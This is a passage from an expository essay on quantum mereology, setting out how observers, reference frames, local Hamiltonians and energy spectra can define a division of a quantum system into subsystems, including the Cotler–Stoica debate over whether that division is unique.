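Replacing the experimenter with any other physical system still requires a prior division. Carral and colleagues consider this option, which makes the TPS relative to that system and to the Hamiltonian for its interaction with the system being divided. They note that an interaction Hamiltonian links two systems, so we can write one down only after separating the observing system from the observed one. A mistaken first guess about the observer may also be hard to correct because, according to *Quantum Structures* (2013), a subsystem in one factorization can be unobservable to an observer who belongs to another.

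Fields reaches a similar conclusion from how people make measurements. The position of a clock's hand does not reveal the time unless we also see the clock's face. Schrödinger cannot find out whether his cat is alive by measuring a single "alive or dead" qubit, because he first has to pick out the cat, perhaps by its coat or its number of legs. An observer has to locate an apparatus and check that it works before measuring anything else with it, and locating the apparatus requires a factorization that separates it from its surroundings. Fields infers that observers need energy and memory to obtain a factorization. Removing one bit of uncertainty about the source of an observation takes energy of the order of kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The observer also needs at least two bits of memory for every degree of freedom being monitored, one for the current reading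 and one for the last. Because this argument is about how observers find systems, it does not show that the world has no parts until somebody looks. It does show that an observer needs physical resources to obtain a list of accessible observables.

Operationalists, who define physical concepts by what people can do, can reply that the list of operations comes first and that nobody has to locate its owner. *Agents, subsystems, and the conservation of information* (Chiribella, 2018) defines an agent as any set of operations chosen from the transformations a system can undergo. The agent's subsystem consists of the degrees of freedom that no independent agent can affect, where two agents are independent if their operations commute. The definition also covers classical systems. Suppose an agent can set the left switch to 0 or to 1 without touching the right one. An operation commutes with both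 of these only if it leaves the left switch alone and its effect on the right one doesn't depend on the left. The agent's subsystem is then a, as a factor of {a, b}. Chiribella calls the agent a "useful personification" and compares it to the probe charge in electromagnetism, an imaginary charge used to explain what an electric field is.

This reply avoids the circle because a set of operations is not a part of the world that we have to find. But sets of operations are at least as plentiful as factorizations, and every one of them counts as an agent under the definition. Chiribella acknowledges that the definition leaves out other aspects of agency, such as gathering information and making decisions. To learn which set of operations belongs to a particular robot, we would again have to know where the robot is. Zanardi's account is best read as a rule that converts facts about access into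 facts about parts, and the facts about access have to come from somewhere else.

### What a designer can still use

The designer of an AI system does know those facts, because they chose its sensors and actuators. The circularity is harmless here because nobody is trying to discover the agent from the physics, and the theory can help check the design. Zanardi and colleagues stress that measurements and controls must induce the same TPS if a subsystem is to be both observable and controllable. A machine that can only flip both light switches together, and can sense only whether they agree, will never detect any effect of its actions. By Chiribella's criterion of independence, the system also has some degrees of freedom to itself if its operations commute with everyone else's. Otherwise, other people's actions can interfere with its own.

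The difficulty with elementary operations also applies here. A designer may allow only a short list of actions, each affecting one harmless variable, but if the system can carry out actions in sequence, the relevant set includes everything those sequences can produce and may be much larger than the list. Adding an actuator can also change what the system's parts are, as it does for the three electrons. These points concern the system's interface with the world and do not establish where inside the machine decisions happen or whether the machine pursues any goal.

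### Where there is no exact tensor product

The three electrons do not quite satisfy the conditions for a TPS. Their space has two blocks, of dimensions 4 × 1 and 2 × 2, so the field and the exchange interactions generate only 16 + 16 = 32 independent operators out of 64. An algebra's centre consists of the operators in it that commute with the whole algebra, and it is trivial if it contains only multiples of the identity. Zanardi proved that two commuting algebras combine like the factors of a tensor product exactly when the centre is trivial. The total spin, which distinguishes the blocks, belongs to both algebras, so the centre here is nontrivial. We obtained the two qubits by keeping only the 2 × 2 block.

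*Operational Quantum Mereology and Minimal Scrambling* (2022) keeps all the blocks. It defines a generalized TPS as an algebra of operators that somebody can implement, paired with its commutant, the set of all operators that commute with it. The space is then a sum of products, one for each block. If the centre is trivial, there is only one product. Otherwise, an agent and environment divided in this way share a variable that both can measure but neither can change. Among these structures, the paper looks for the one that the dynamics scrambles least. *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* (2025) studies families of these structures, where each structure corresponds to a different set of operations available to the observer.

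Identical particles cause a different problem. The state of several fermions, such as electrons, must change sign when any two are exchanged, so the allowed states form only a subspace of the product space. Two fermions sharing three single-particle states cannot both occupy the same one, so their joint state space has only three dimensions. Because three is prime, this space cannot be factored into particles or any other parts. Physicists often treat the single-particle states as the parts instead, each either empty or occupied. Even then, the operators that add fermions to different single-particle states do not commute, because reversing their order reverses the sign of the result. Only combinations with an even number of such operators behave like observables of separate parts. Zanardi and colleagues mention the more general case of superselection rules, which forbid operations that change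 some quantity, such as the number of particles. The remaining operations may induce a new TPS or none. Viola and Barnum, in *Entanglement and Subsystems, Entanglement beyond Subsystems, and All That*, question whether a preferred set of observables always leads to preferred subsystems, and consider defining entanglement relative to the observables alone.

In gauge theories, which include electromagnetism, the mathematics contains redundant variables, and only states that satisfy a constraint are physical. As a small example, suppose we require two qubits to have matching values. The permitted states α|00⟩ + β|11⟩ form a two-dimensional space, which is too small to divide into subsystems even though we began with two qubits. Ali Ahmad, Galley and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum Relativity of Subsystems*, emphasize that the physical state space does not inherit the tensor product of the larger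 space containing it. In electromagnetism, the total charge inside a region fixes the total electric flux through the region's surface, so nobody can change that charge without also changing the field at the boundary. Höhn, Kotecha and Mele (2023), in *Quantum Frame Relativity of Subsystems, Correlations and Thermodynamics*, expect that a tensor product structure across subsystems will not in general make sense in field theories of this kind. Physicists define regions in these theories using extra reference variables called edge modes. Even the division between light and matter depends on a choice of gauge, according to *The gauge-relativity of quantum light, matter, and information* (2023).

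Quantum field theory does not divide the field into tensor factors, even when there is no constraint and the centre is trivial. In Chiribella's description of the algebraic version, physicists start with a single system, the field, and no way of decomposing it is privileged. They assign an algebra of observables to each region, and the algebras of regions that cannot influence each other commute. A region's algebra and its commutant typically share only multiples of the identity and together generate all the operators. They therefore satisfy all three of the conditions on Carral and colleagues' list, yet they do not correspond to two tensor factors. The theorem fails because the space has infinitely many dimensions. In finite dimensions, every algebra with a trivial centre is of von Neumann's type I, which means that it consists of all the operators on one tensor factor. The algebras of regions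 are of type III. In every state of the field, such a region is entangled with its immediate surroundings.

Leaving a gap around the region solves the problem in many models, including the standard theories of free particles. These models have the split property, which means that some type I algebra contains everything observable in the region and commutes with everything observable beyond the gap. This gives an exact TPS, with the region in one factor and everything beyond the gap in the other. The TPS isn't unique, because the gap can be divided between the factors in many ways. In such a theory, a robot with a perfectly sharp surface has no tensor factor of its own, but it can have one if we accept an arbitrary division of a thin layer around it.

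### Subsystems relative to a reference frame

So far, the observer has been outside the system with a set of instruments. Ali Ahmad and colleagues consider the case where part of the system has to serve as the reference frame for the rest. They prove that the observables of a subsystem C relative to frame A form a different algebra from those relative to frame B, so different frames generally yield different factorizations.

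For example, suppose we can observe only whether any two of three switches, A, B and C, agree. Flipping all three changes nothing observable, so the eight configurations reduce to four states. If A is the reference, the natural variables are whether B and C each differ from A. If B is the reference, they are whether A and C each differ from B. Any two of the three possible comparisons determine the third, just as with the bits a, b and c in the earlier example. Each choice of reference switch selects one of the three factorizations.

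If we replace the switches with qubits, entanglement also depends on the frame. Suppose that, relative to A, qubits B and C are in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Relative to B, the same physical state has A in an equal superposition of agreeing and disagreeing with B, while C definitely agrees with B, so A and C are not entangled.

Ali Ahmad and colleagues also give an example in which whether particles form separate subsystems depends on the reference frame. Two free particles A and B and an ideal clock C obey the constraint p_A²/2 + p_B²/2 + p_C = 0, where the p's are momenta and p_C may be any real number. Relative to the clock, A and B are separate subsystems, because p_C can balance any two kinetic energies. Relative to B, p_C cannot exceed −p_A²/2, because B's kinetic energy cannot be negative. The clock's possible momenta therefore depend on A's energy, so the state space does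 not factor into A and C. It can still be factored in other ways, but those factors mix A with C.

Höhn and colleagues compare this to special relativity, in which observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. For ideal frames with finite symmetry groups, they show that a subsystem may be isolated or in thermal equilibrium relative to one frame but not relative to another. In a qubit example, changing the frame turns a positive temperature into a negative one.

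An exact, invertible transformation connects the descriptions in different frames, so observers who divide the world differently can still agree on what is happening. But the construction does not help find the observers, because Ali Ahmad and colleagues begin with a larger space that is already a product of three systems, A, B and C, and each frame is one of them.

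## Local interactions as the criterion

Observers differ in what they can measure and control, but the Hamiltonian is the same for all of them. In most physical systems, the parts interact only a few at a time, as when electrons repel each other in pairs. Cotler and colleagues used this pattern as a criterion for choosing the parts. They asked whether, given only the spectrum of a Hamiltonian, there is a TPS in which the Hamiltonian is k-local, meaning that each of its terms involves at most k factors, and if so, whether that TPS is unique.

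Choosing a TPS for a fixed Hamiltonian amounts to writing that Hamiltonian as a matrix on a fixed set of qubits. Different TPSs generally give different matrices, but these all have the same spectrum, and every matrix with that spectrum comes from some TPS. Asking whether the Hamiltonian is k-local in some TPS is therefore the same as asking whether any k-local Hamiltonian on n qubits has its spectrum.

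### Terms with one, two or more bodies

Each qubit has three Pauli operators. The operator σᶻ leaves |0⟩ alone and reverses the sign of |1⟩, σˣ swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, and σʸ equals iσˣσᶻ. Together with the identity, they form a basis for the operators on one qubit, and their products form a basis for the operators on many. Every Hamiltonian on n qubits therefore has exactly one expansion of the form

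H = a₀ + Σ aᵢᵅ σᵢᵅ + Σ aᵢⱼᵅᵝ σᵢᵅσⱼᵝ + Σ aᵢⱼₖᵅᵝᵞ σᵢᵅσⱼᵝσₖᵞ + …

Here i < j < k label the qubits, and α, β and γ each stand for x, y or z. The one-body terms give the energy of each qubit by itself, the two-body terms describe interactions between pairs, and so on. A 2-local Hamiltonian has no terms involving more than two qubits. Rotating the basis inside a qubit mixes that qubit's three Pauli operators but doesn't change how many qubits a term involves, so k-locality depends only on the Hamiltonian and the TPS. For factors with d states, d² − 1 operators replace the three Pauli operators.

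With two qubits, the expansion has 1 + 6 + 9 = 16 coefficients, as many as any Hamiltonian on a four-dimensional space requires. Every two-qubit Hamiltonian is therefore 2-local in every TPS, and the same holds for two factors of any size. This means 2-locality cannot rule out any division of the world directly into an agent and its environment. It can help us find an agent only if we first use it to identify smaller parts.

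With three qubits, allowing at most two-body interactions excludes the 27 three-body terms, though a change of tensor product structure (TPS) can sometimes remove such a term. Loizeau, Morone and Sels (2023) give the example σ₁ˣσ₂ˣσ₃ˣ in *Unveiling Order from Chaos by approximate 2-localization of random matrices*. Its eigenvalues are +1 and −1, each occurring four times. On three qubits, σ₁ˣ has the same eigenvalues with the same multiplicities, so in some TPS the three-body interaction is a term acting on a single qubit.

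### Too many energies, too few couplings

Most Hamiltonians have no local TPS at all, and Cotler and colleagues show this by counting. A k-local Hamiltonian on n factors of dimension d has

s = Σⱼ C(n, j)(d² − 1)ʲ

parameters, where j runs from 0 to k and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j factors out of n. For qubits and k = 2 this is 1 + 3n + 9n(n − 1)/2, which grows like n², while the number of energies is 2ⁿ. At ten qubits, the spectra of 2-local Hamiltonians fill at most a 436-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space, much as a curve covers none of the area of a page. A random Hamiltonian has zero probability of lying on it.

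The count slightly overstates which sets of energies local Hamiltonians can produce, because 3n of the parameters only rotate individual qubits and don't affect any energy. After we subtract them, random Hamiltonians already lack a local form at eight qubits.

| Qubits | Energies | Parameters of a 2-local Hamiltonian | Without rotations inside qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 37 | 28 |
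| 6 | 64 | 154 | 136 |
| 8 | 256 | 277 | 253 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 436 | 406 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,771 | 1,711 |

### Two Ising chains with the same energies

Some Hamiltonians have more than one local TPS. The standard example is the Ising model, a row of spins (qubits) in which neighbours interact and a field acts on each spin. For two spins, with coupling J and field h, it is

H = Jσ₁ᶻσ₂ᶻ + h(σ₁ˣ + σ₂ˣ).

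Now define a second pair of spins by

μ₁ˣ = σ₁ᶻσ₂ᶻ, μ₁ᶻ = σ₁ˣ, μ₂ˣ = σ₂ᶻ, μ₂ᶻ = σ₁ˣσ₂ˣ.

Both operators of the first new spin commute with both operators of the second, and within each new spin they behave like ordinary Pauli operators, so they define a TPS. It is the quantum version of the pair {b, c}, because μ₁ˣ records whether the original spins agree and μ₂ˣ records the value of the second. Since σ₂ˣ = μ₁ᶻμ₂ᶻ, the Hamiltonian becomes

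H = Jμ₁ˣ + hμ₁ᶻ + hμ₁ᶻμ₂ᶻ.

At h = 0, the original spins interact through Jσ₁ᶻσ₂ᶻ, but the new ones do not interact, because only Jμ₁ˣ remains. At J = 0, the new spins interact and the original ones do not. When neither J nor h is zero, the forms still differ, because the original spins each have a field of strength h, while one new spin has a field of strength √(J² + h²) and the other has none. Rotating the spins individually cannot change these strengths.

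A two-spin system cannot test the criterion, because every Hamiltonian on two spins is 2-local, but the construction extends to a chain of any length. Each μᵢˣ compares two neighbouring spins, and each μᵢᶻ flips every spin from the start of the chain up to the i-th. In the new variables the Hamiltonian is again a chain with interactions only between neighbours, with J and h exchanged and some extra terms at the ends. Cotler and colleagues call two TPSs duals if the Hamiltonian is k-local in both and takes a different form in each. They do not count the forms as different if one is just the transpose of the other, which amounts to replacing the imaginary unit i by −i. They searched by computer for other chains with the Ising spectrum and found many duals.

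### A theorem that needs an example

Cotler and colleagues argue that such cases are exceptions. Their theorem applies to linear spaces of Hamiltonians, such as the space of all 2-local Hamiltonians on ten qubits. If at least one Hamiltonian in the space has no duals, then almost all have none, and the exceptions have measure zero. For a Hamiltonian without duals, the local TPS is unique up to other TPSs in which the Hamiltonian takes the same form. This qualification later caused a dispute.

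The conclusion is plausible because ten qubits, for example, have 1,024 energies to determine only 406 parameters. This count doesn't prove it, however, because a Hamiltonian and its transpose always have the same energies, however many there are, and there might also be a less obvious Hamiltonian with the same energies.

The proof has two stages. In the first, Cotler and colleagues apply a small unitary transformation, which preserves the spectrum, to a Hamiltonian H and ask when the result stays in the class. To first order, the change is i(VH − HV) for some Hermitian operator V. If V commutes with H, H does not change, and if V only rotates individual factors, the TPS stays the same. Any other V that keeps H in the class might lead to a dual arbitrarily close by. Whether such a V exists depends on the rank of a matrix built from the coefficients of H. A nonzero determinant of a square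 submatrix gives a minimum for that rank, and this determinant is a polynomial in the coefficients. A polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere, so a single suitable Hamiltonian without nearby duals guarantees that almost all Hamiltonians in the class have none, and therefore that almost all have at most finitely many duals.

The second stage uses algebraic geometry to prove that almost every Hamiltonian in the class has the same number of duals, provided that non-Hermitian matrices also count as duals. The equation z² = c illustrates why they must count. It has two complex solutions for every c except 0, but it has two real solutions when c is positive and none when c is negative. If one suitable Hamiltonian has no duals, even among non-Hermitian matrices, then almost every Hamiltonian in the class has none.

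The result therefore depends entirely on finding an example. In *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025) call this dependence an important weakness. Cotler and colleagues looked for examples numerically. For the first stage, they generated a random 2-local Hamiltonian on ten qubits and calculated which 2-local changes to it leave all 1,024 energies the same to first order. These changes formed a 30-dimensional space, and rotations of the individual qubits account for all 30 dimensions. Almost all 2-local Hamiltonians on ten qubits therefore have finitely many 2-local duals, possibly none. Ten-qubit chains with random interactions between neighbours passed the same test.

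The second stage is harder to check, so Cotler and colleagues tested a much smaller class, chains of six qubits in which every qubit and every link is alike. (They give the length as six when they state the result, but as seven and ten elsewhere.) Such a Hamiltonian has 12 coefficients, or nine after a suitable choice of axes. For each of 1,000 random examples, they started from a random point and searched for matrices with the same spectrum. Every search ended at the original Hamiltonian or at one that differed from it only by rotations, a reflection of the chain or transposition. Such a search could miss a dual that few starting points lead to. They reply that if such duals existed, some of the 1,000 Hamiltonians would probably have been the hard-to-find ones, and the search would have ended at their easier-to-find partners. This is good evidence for one small and very regular class, but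 they describe it as probabilistic.

The calculations do not show whether the finite number of duals is zero for general 2-local Hamiltonians, even at ten qubits. A proof for every system size would need a family of examples, which Cotler and colleagues suspect exists. They do not extend the theorem to fermions, gauge theories, or infinite systems, where energies can depend on the couplings in ways that no polynomial describes.

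Even with a complete proof, the theorem's result for one class of Hamiltonians would not automatically hold for a smaller class within it, because the measure-zero set of exceptions could contain the entire smaller class. For example, chains with identical links have measure zero among 2-local Hamiltonians, so all of them could have duals even if almost no 2-local Hamiltonian does. The Hamiltonians that physicists use tend to have many symmetries, and the Ising chain shows that a symmetric Hamiltonian can be an exception.

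### Approximately local Hamiltonians

Real interactions may be only approximately k-local. Cotler and colleagues left this case open, but they thought most Hamiltonians might not be even close to local, because a local Hamiltonian has far fewer parameters than energies. Loizeau and colleagues found the opposite in numerical tests. They generated 200 random Hamiltonians of each size, with real entries, and adjusted the couplings of a 2-local Hamiltonian to match each one's energies as closely as possible. Up to six qubits, the match was exact to the computer's precision. Beyond six, an error remained, but it shrank exponentially as they added qubits, up to 14, the largest size they tested. At that size, 483 couplings reproduced 16,384 energies almost perfectly. When the fitted Hamiltonian had no interactions, the error stopped falling at about ten qubits.

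Large systems are easier to fit because a large random matrix has a list of energies that stays close to a smooth curve, and this curve is nearly the same for every such matrix. The energies stay close to the curve because neighbouring levels repel each other.

Hamiltonians with less typical spectra may have no exact 2-local form in any TPS. Suppose a Hamiltonian is a projector of rank K, meaning that it gives energy 1 to K mutually perpendicular states and energy 0 to every state perpendicular to those. Loizeau and colleagues prove that it can be 2-local in some TPS only if K is at least 2ᴺ divided by the number of Pauli products that involve at most two of the N qubits. For 20 qubits, K must be at least 593, so a Hamiltonian that gives energy 1 to just one state out of about a million has no exact 2-local form.

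Relaxing the criterion makes uniqueness much less likely. Loizeau and colleagues also fitted random spectra using only products of the form σᵢᶻσⱼᶻ, for up to 20 qubits, and the error again fell exponentially. All the terms in such a Hamiltonian commute, and its energy eigenstates can all be product states, whereas the eigenstates of the more general fits look like those of a chaotic system. The same random spectrum can therefore have two approximately 2-local forms in which the parts behave quite differently. Loizeau and colleagues also find that many combinations of the couplings barely affect the energies, which they regard as a virtue because the fit needs no fine-tuning. But this also means that someone trying to identify the parts would find many different sets of interactions that fit almost equally well.

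### Splitting a list of energies

Loizeau and Sels (2024, *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*) drop the requirement that parts interact in pairs and look for two halves that interact as little as possible. If the halves do not interact at all, each energy of the whole is the sum of an energy of one half and an energy of the other. Finding the halves then means finding two sets of numbers whose sums are the energies of the whole. The energies 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the two non-interacting qubits in the earlier example are the sums of one number from {0, 2} and one from {0, 1}. No other two pairs work, except those made by adding a constant to one pair and subtracting it from the other.

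For N qubits, the solver must reproduce 2ᴺ energies from two lists of 2^(N/2) numbers. Random spectra have no exact solution in general, but the largest error, relative to the largest energy, fell exponentially with the size of the system. Loizeau and Sels leave open whether the best split is unique, apart from changes inside each half. The halves may also be normal modes rather than objects, as with the coupled oscillators.

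Loizeau and Sels also propose a way to count the parts. The total energy of many independent parts is the sum of their energies, so the distribution of energy levels approaches a bell curve. If we rescale the energy levels to have mean 0 and variance 1, the average of their fourth powers is 3 for an exact bell curve and 3 − 2/M for M identical two-level parts, or 2.8 for ten parts. In principle, someone could count the parts inside a sealed box by heating it, because the relation between its energy and its temperature determines the distribution of levels.

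In their more general derivation, however, M is the number of terms in the Hamiltonian, not the number of parts. The two are proportional if each part interacts with only a few others, but if every pair of the n parts interacts, M grows like n². We would therefore have to know roughly how the parts interact before we could use M to count them. The method also gives no information about how many states each part has.

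### From pairwise interactions to space

A 2-local Hamiltonian need not be local in space, which requires an arrangement of the parts in which each interacts only with those nearby. Soulas and colleagues imagine an Ising chain in which each spin also interacts with the one a thousand places along, and this Hamiltonian is still 2-local. Newtonian gravity is 2-local too, since bodies attract in pairs, but its range is infinite. Conversely, a theory in which many fields interact at a single point is local in space even though its terms involve many fields. The approximate forms that Loizeau and colleagues found are not local in space, because any qubit may interact with any other.

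The distinction between locality in space and 2-locality affects the best argument for using locality as a criterion. Cotler and colleagues suggest that local interactions may be essential for observers. If an observer occupied a few factors of a TPS with non-local interactions, the observer would soon spread over the whole system. This argument avoids the circularity in Zanardi's proposal because it assumes only that observers exist, not that we know which part of the world they are. But it supports locality in space much better than 2-locality, since a Hamiltonian that couples every pair of qubits could also disperse an observer quickly. Cotler and colleagues add that even interactions between neighbours can be so strong and chaotic that nothing stays localized.

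Cao, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Wave packets from the spectrum*, construct a spatial arrangement from a random Hamiltonian on 11 qubits. They split off a qubit that interacts as little as possible with the rest, then repeat the procedure on what is left until the whole space consists of such qubits. These qubits resemble the normal modes of the oscillators, so Cao and colleagues treat them as waves of different wavelengths and combine them into sites along a line. A packet that starts on a few neighbouring sites can then stay together for some time and travel along the line, whereas in the original description it disperses.

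According to Cao and colleagues, any Hamiltonian can be made to look like such a theory, and its spectrum determines how fast waves of each length travel. This weakens the criterion as a guide to the parts of our own world, because if even a random Hamiltonian has a description with moving packets, finding one does not show that it is the description that contains agents. The sites are also places rather than bodies, so a further step would have to group them into objects.

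### Agents and causal order

All of this work takes time for granted, because it starts from a Hamiltonian. *Causality from the spectrum* (Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a process matrix, an operator that gives the probabilities of results in several laboratories without assuming that any laboratory acts before another. Each agent consists of one factor for its input and one for its output, so changing the TPS changes who the agents are, but it does not change the matrix's eigenvalues.

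Kushwaha and colleagues ask which lists of eigenvalues allow the agents to act in a definite sequence. If some agent comes last, nothing can depend on that agent's output. The process matrix then acts as a multiple of the identity on the output factor, so the number of times each eigenvalue occurs is divisible by that factor's dimension. They prove that this divisibility is also sufficient, under a mild restriction on the dimensions. In one well-known two-agent process, the original agents have no definite order, but the eigenvalues are 0 and ½, eight times each, so other agents can be chosen who act in sequence.

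The eigenvalues of a random matrix are all different, so the matrix cannot have an exact order if the last agent has a nontrivial output. Kushwaha and colleagues show that the matrix is still close to an ordered one when the dimension D is large, with an average squared distance of at most 2D/(D² + 1). That bound alone is weak evidence of this, because it is also the average squared size of the normalized matrix. But in their exact formula, the distance depends on how much the eigenvalues vary within groups of neighbours, and neighbouring eigenvalues of a large random matrix are nearly equal. The approximation fails if a single eigenvalue keeps a fixed share of the total as D grows.

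An order obtained in this way applies only to the new agents. A new agent's input may combine one old agent's output with another's input, so the result does not show which of the original agents acted first. The eigenvalues also do not determine how many agents there are. Suppose there are three pairs of input and output qubits, and the greatest common divisor of the eigenvalues' multiplicities is 2. Three agents with one pair each can then act in sequence. If the last two merge into one agent, the final output has dimension 4, which does not divide every multiplicity, so the same eigenvalues no longer allow an exact order.

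## When two factorizations count as the same

Where Cotler and colleagues' theorem applies, the Hamiltonian determines a local TPS only up to other TPSs in which it takes the same form. Anyone who wants to identify a system's parts from its Hamiltonian therefore has to decide whether such TPSs are really the same.

The earlier rule for the two light switches replaces b with a XOR b. Under this rule, a controls the other bit in both {a, b} and {a, c}, and one step turns the first factorization into the second. Describing how the bits influence each other wouldn't distinguish these factorizations, but the bit that a controls can have different values in each. If the switches start in the state 10, b goes through 0, 1, 0, 1 while c goes through 1, 0, 1, 0. The two factorizations are distinct because they sort the states differently, but they are equivalent with respect to the dynamics. The pair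 {b, c}, whose bits trade values at every step, is not equivalent to either.

### Hilbert space fundamentalism

The difference matters most to physicists who want to derive the parts of the world from something simpler. Hilbert space fundamentalism is the thesis that a Hilbert space, a Hamiltonian and a state vector determine everything else about the physical world, including its subsystems and space. In *Mad-dog Everettianism* (2019), which Stoica quotes, Carroll and Singh hold that the most basic description of the world consists of the Hamiltonian's spectrum and the components of one vector, and that everything else is "emergent from these minimal elements". Carroll wrote in 2022 that what fundamentally exists is "completely and exactly represented by a vector in an abstract Hilbert space".

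Stoica rejects the thesis but fairly explains its appeal. A Hilbert space comes with all its operators, so calling one of them "position" seems only to label something that was already there. Any content the label has ought to show up in the operator's spectrum and in its relations to the Hamiltonian and the other operators. Stated precisely, the thesis is that two triples of Hilbert space, Hamiltonian and state describe the same physical reality if and only if a unitary transformation turns one into the other.

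The thesis succeeds only if it yields a TPS, and Carroll thought Cotler and colleagues had provided one. Soulas and colleagues quote a passage in which Carroll wrote that a local factorization, when it exists, is "unique up to irrelevant internal transformations", and concluded that the spectrum is enough to identify the structure of space.

### The symmetries of a Hamiltonian

Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, argues that no method can extract a single TPS from a Hamiltonian. Suppose a criterion such as k-locality selects a TPS for the Hamiltonian H, and let S be a unitary that commutes with H. The criterion depends only on how the Hamiltonian and the TPS are related, so it still holds when S is applied to both. Since SHS† = H, the transformed TPS meets the criterion for the same Hamiltonian. It is a different TPS unless S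 only acts inside the factors or reorders them.

Time evolution provides unitaries of this kind. In units where ħ = 1, the operator e^(−iHt) moves a state forward by a time t and commutes with H. Soulas and colleagues prove that these operators preserve a TPS at all times only if the factors do not interact. If the evolution acts on each factor separately at every moment, its derivative at t = 0 is a sum of terms that each involve one factor, and so is H. The evolution cannot reorder the factors, because it starts from the identity and proceeds continuously. So whenever the factors interact, time evolution generates a continuous family of distinct TPSs that all meet the criterion.

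The Hamiltonian 2a + b, with energies 0, 1, 2 and 3, becomes 3a + c − 2ac in the factorization {a, c}, where the qubits interact. Suppose the state |ψ⟩ starts as an equal superposition of |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩. After a time t, its coefficients are ½, ½e^(−it), ½e^(−2it) and ½e^(−3it). By the test for {a, c} in the earlier table, |ψ⟩ is a product state if the first and third coefficients have the same product as the second and fourth. The difference between these two products has magnitude ½|sin t|, so in {a, c} the state is unentangled at t = 0 and maximally entangled at t = π/2.

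If we instead keep the state fixed and move the TPS {a, c} forward by π/2, the new TPS assigns the same values of a and c to the four energy states, and the Hamiltonian is still 3a + c − 2ac. Only the phases differ. But |ψ⟩ is unentangled in the old TPS and maximally entangled in the new one.

If the factors don't interact, time evolution produces no alternative factorizations, but Stoica covers that case by counting symmetries. When the energies are all different, the unitaries that commute with H are the ones that multiply each energy state by its own phase, so for two qubits they have four parameters. The unitaries that preserve a two-qubit TPS have seven, three for each qubit and one for the overall phase. If H determined the TPS, the four-parameter family would have to lie inside the seven-parameter one, and the parameter counts don't rule that out. In a later paper, Stoica nevertheless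 relies on this comparison of whole groups, which gives a contradiction only for four or more qubits.

The 2024 paper has a better argument. For two qubits, the phase changes form a four-parameter family, and they all commute with one another. A commuting family of unitaries that preserve the TPS has at most one relative phase for each qubit plus the overall phase, which makes three parameters for two qubits, so the phase changes cannot all preserve the TPS.

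| Qubits | Phases that leave H unchanged | All parameters that preserve the TPS | Largest commuting family that preserves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 31 | 11 |

Stoica gives only upper limits on the size of commuting families, but the argument needs a family that reaches the limit. Soulas and colleagues point out that the phase changes themselves form such a family. Repeated energies only add symmetries, so the conclusion holds for every Hamiltonian. Subtracting the last column from the second gives a lower bound on how many numbers are needed to specify one of the equivalent TPSs. This bound is 1 for two qubits and 1,013 for ten.

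The quantum structure does not determine a unique set of position operators, just as it does not determine a unique division into subsystems. Stoica (2022), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, applies a time-evolution operator to the position and momentum operators of a set of particles. The new operators have the same spectra as the old ones, and the Hamiltonian is the same function of them. But when applied to the present state, the new position operators give the particles' positions at some other time. A planet, for example, would appear at a different point in its orbit.

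### How both results can hold

Cotler and colleagues seem to have proved that the local tensor product structure (TPS) is usually unique, provided there is an example without duals, while Stoica seems to have proved that it is never unique. Soulas and colleagues resolved the conflict in December 2025 by separating two meanings of "unique".

Cotler and colleagues identify a TPS only by its relation to the Hamiltonian, so they count two pairs of Hamiltonian and TPS as equivalent if a single unitary turns one pair into the other. Soulas and colleagues call a TPS relationally unique if every alternative is equivalent to it in this sense. Stoica's theorem rules out absolute uniqueness, which would require exactly one TPS. Stoica obtains each alternative by applying a symmetry of the Hamiltonian, so all of them are equivalent in Cotler and colleagues' sense, and the two theorems are compatible.

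Soulas and colleagues illustrate how much the two notions differ by counting the ways to choose a vector of length 1 in a Hilbert space with no other structure. There are infinitely many in the absolute sense but only one in the relational sense, because nothing in the space distinguishes one such vector from another.

The distinction undermines Carroll's use of the theorem. The transformations Carroll called irrelevant are irrelevant only if one considers just the Hamiltonian and the TPS. Carroll and Singh's programme also uses the state. It treats the factors as regions of space and infers the distances between them from their mutual information, which measures how strongly they are correlated. In the example above, the two qubits in the same state |ψ⟩ have no mutual information in {a, c} but two bits, the maximum, in the shifted TPS. On this approach, two regions could be neighbours in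 one TPS and far apart in an equivalent one.

Little disagreement remains on this point. Stoica reports that Daniel Ranard, one of Cotler's co-authors, agreed in July 2025 that "unique up to an equivalence" should not be used to mean "unique". But Stoica objects to the label "absolute", and says that the 2022 paper counts two structures as different only if an observation could distinguish them. Equivalent TPSs count as different by that test if there is a state to observe, because the same state can be more entangled relative to one TPS than to another.

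### Using the state to select one factorization

A state that can distinguish between equivalent TPSs may also help to choose one. Soulas and colleagues prove that a Hamiltonian and a state together can select exactly one TPS, provided that the energies are all different and the state has a nonzero component along every energy eigenstate.

They first observe that under these conditions the Hamiltonian and the state share no symmetries. Multiplying the energy states by different phases leaves H unchanged but changes |ψ⟩. The distinction between relational and absolute uniqueness then disappears, because no transformation can turn one TPS into another without changing H or |ψ⟩.

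The Hamiltonian H and the state |ψ⟩ also let us specify every other vector in the space, because each one equals R(H)|ψ⟩ for some polynomial R. Applying R(H) to |ψ⟩ multiplies the component with energy E by R(E). Because the energies differ, we can choose R to take any values we like at them, and because no component of |ψ⟩ is zero, the result can be any vector. With the energies 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the equal superposition, for example, the polynomial R(x) = −(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/3 equals 2 at x = 0 and vanishes at the other energies, so R(H)|ψ⟩ is the state of lowest energy.

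Finally, Soulas and colleagues prescribe the entanglement entropy of each factor in the state R(H)|ψ⟩, for every polynomial R. This entropy is zero if the factor is not entangled with the rest. If two TPSs both match the prescribed values, every vector has the same entropies in both, so the same vectors are product states in both. The two TPSs are therefore the same, because the complete set of product states identifies a TPS.

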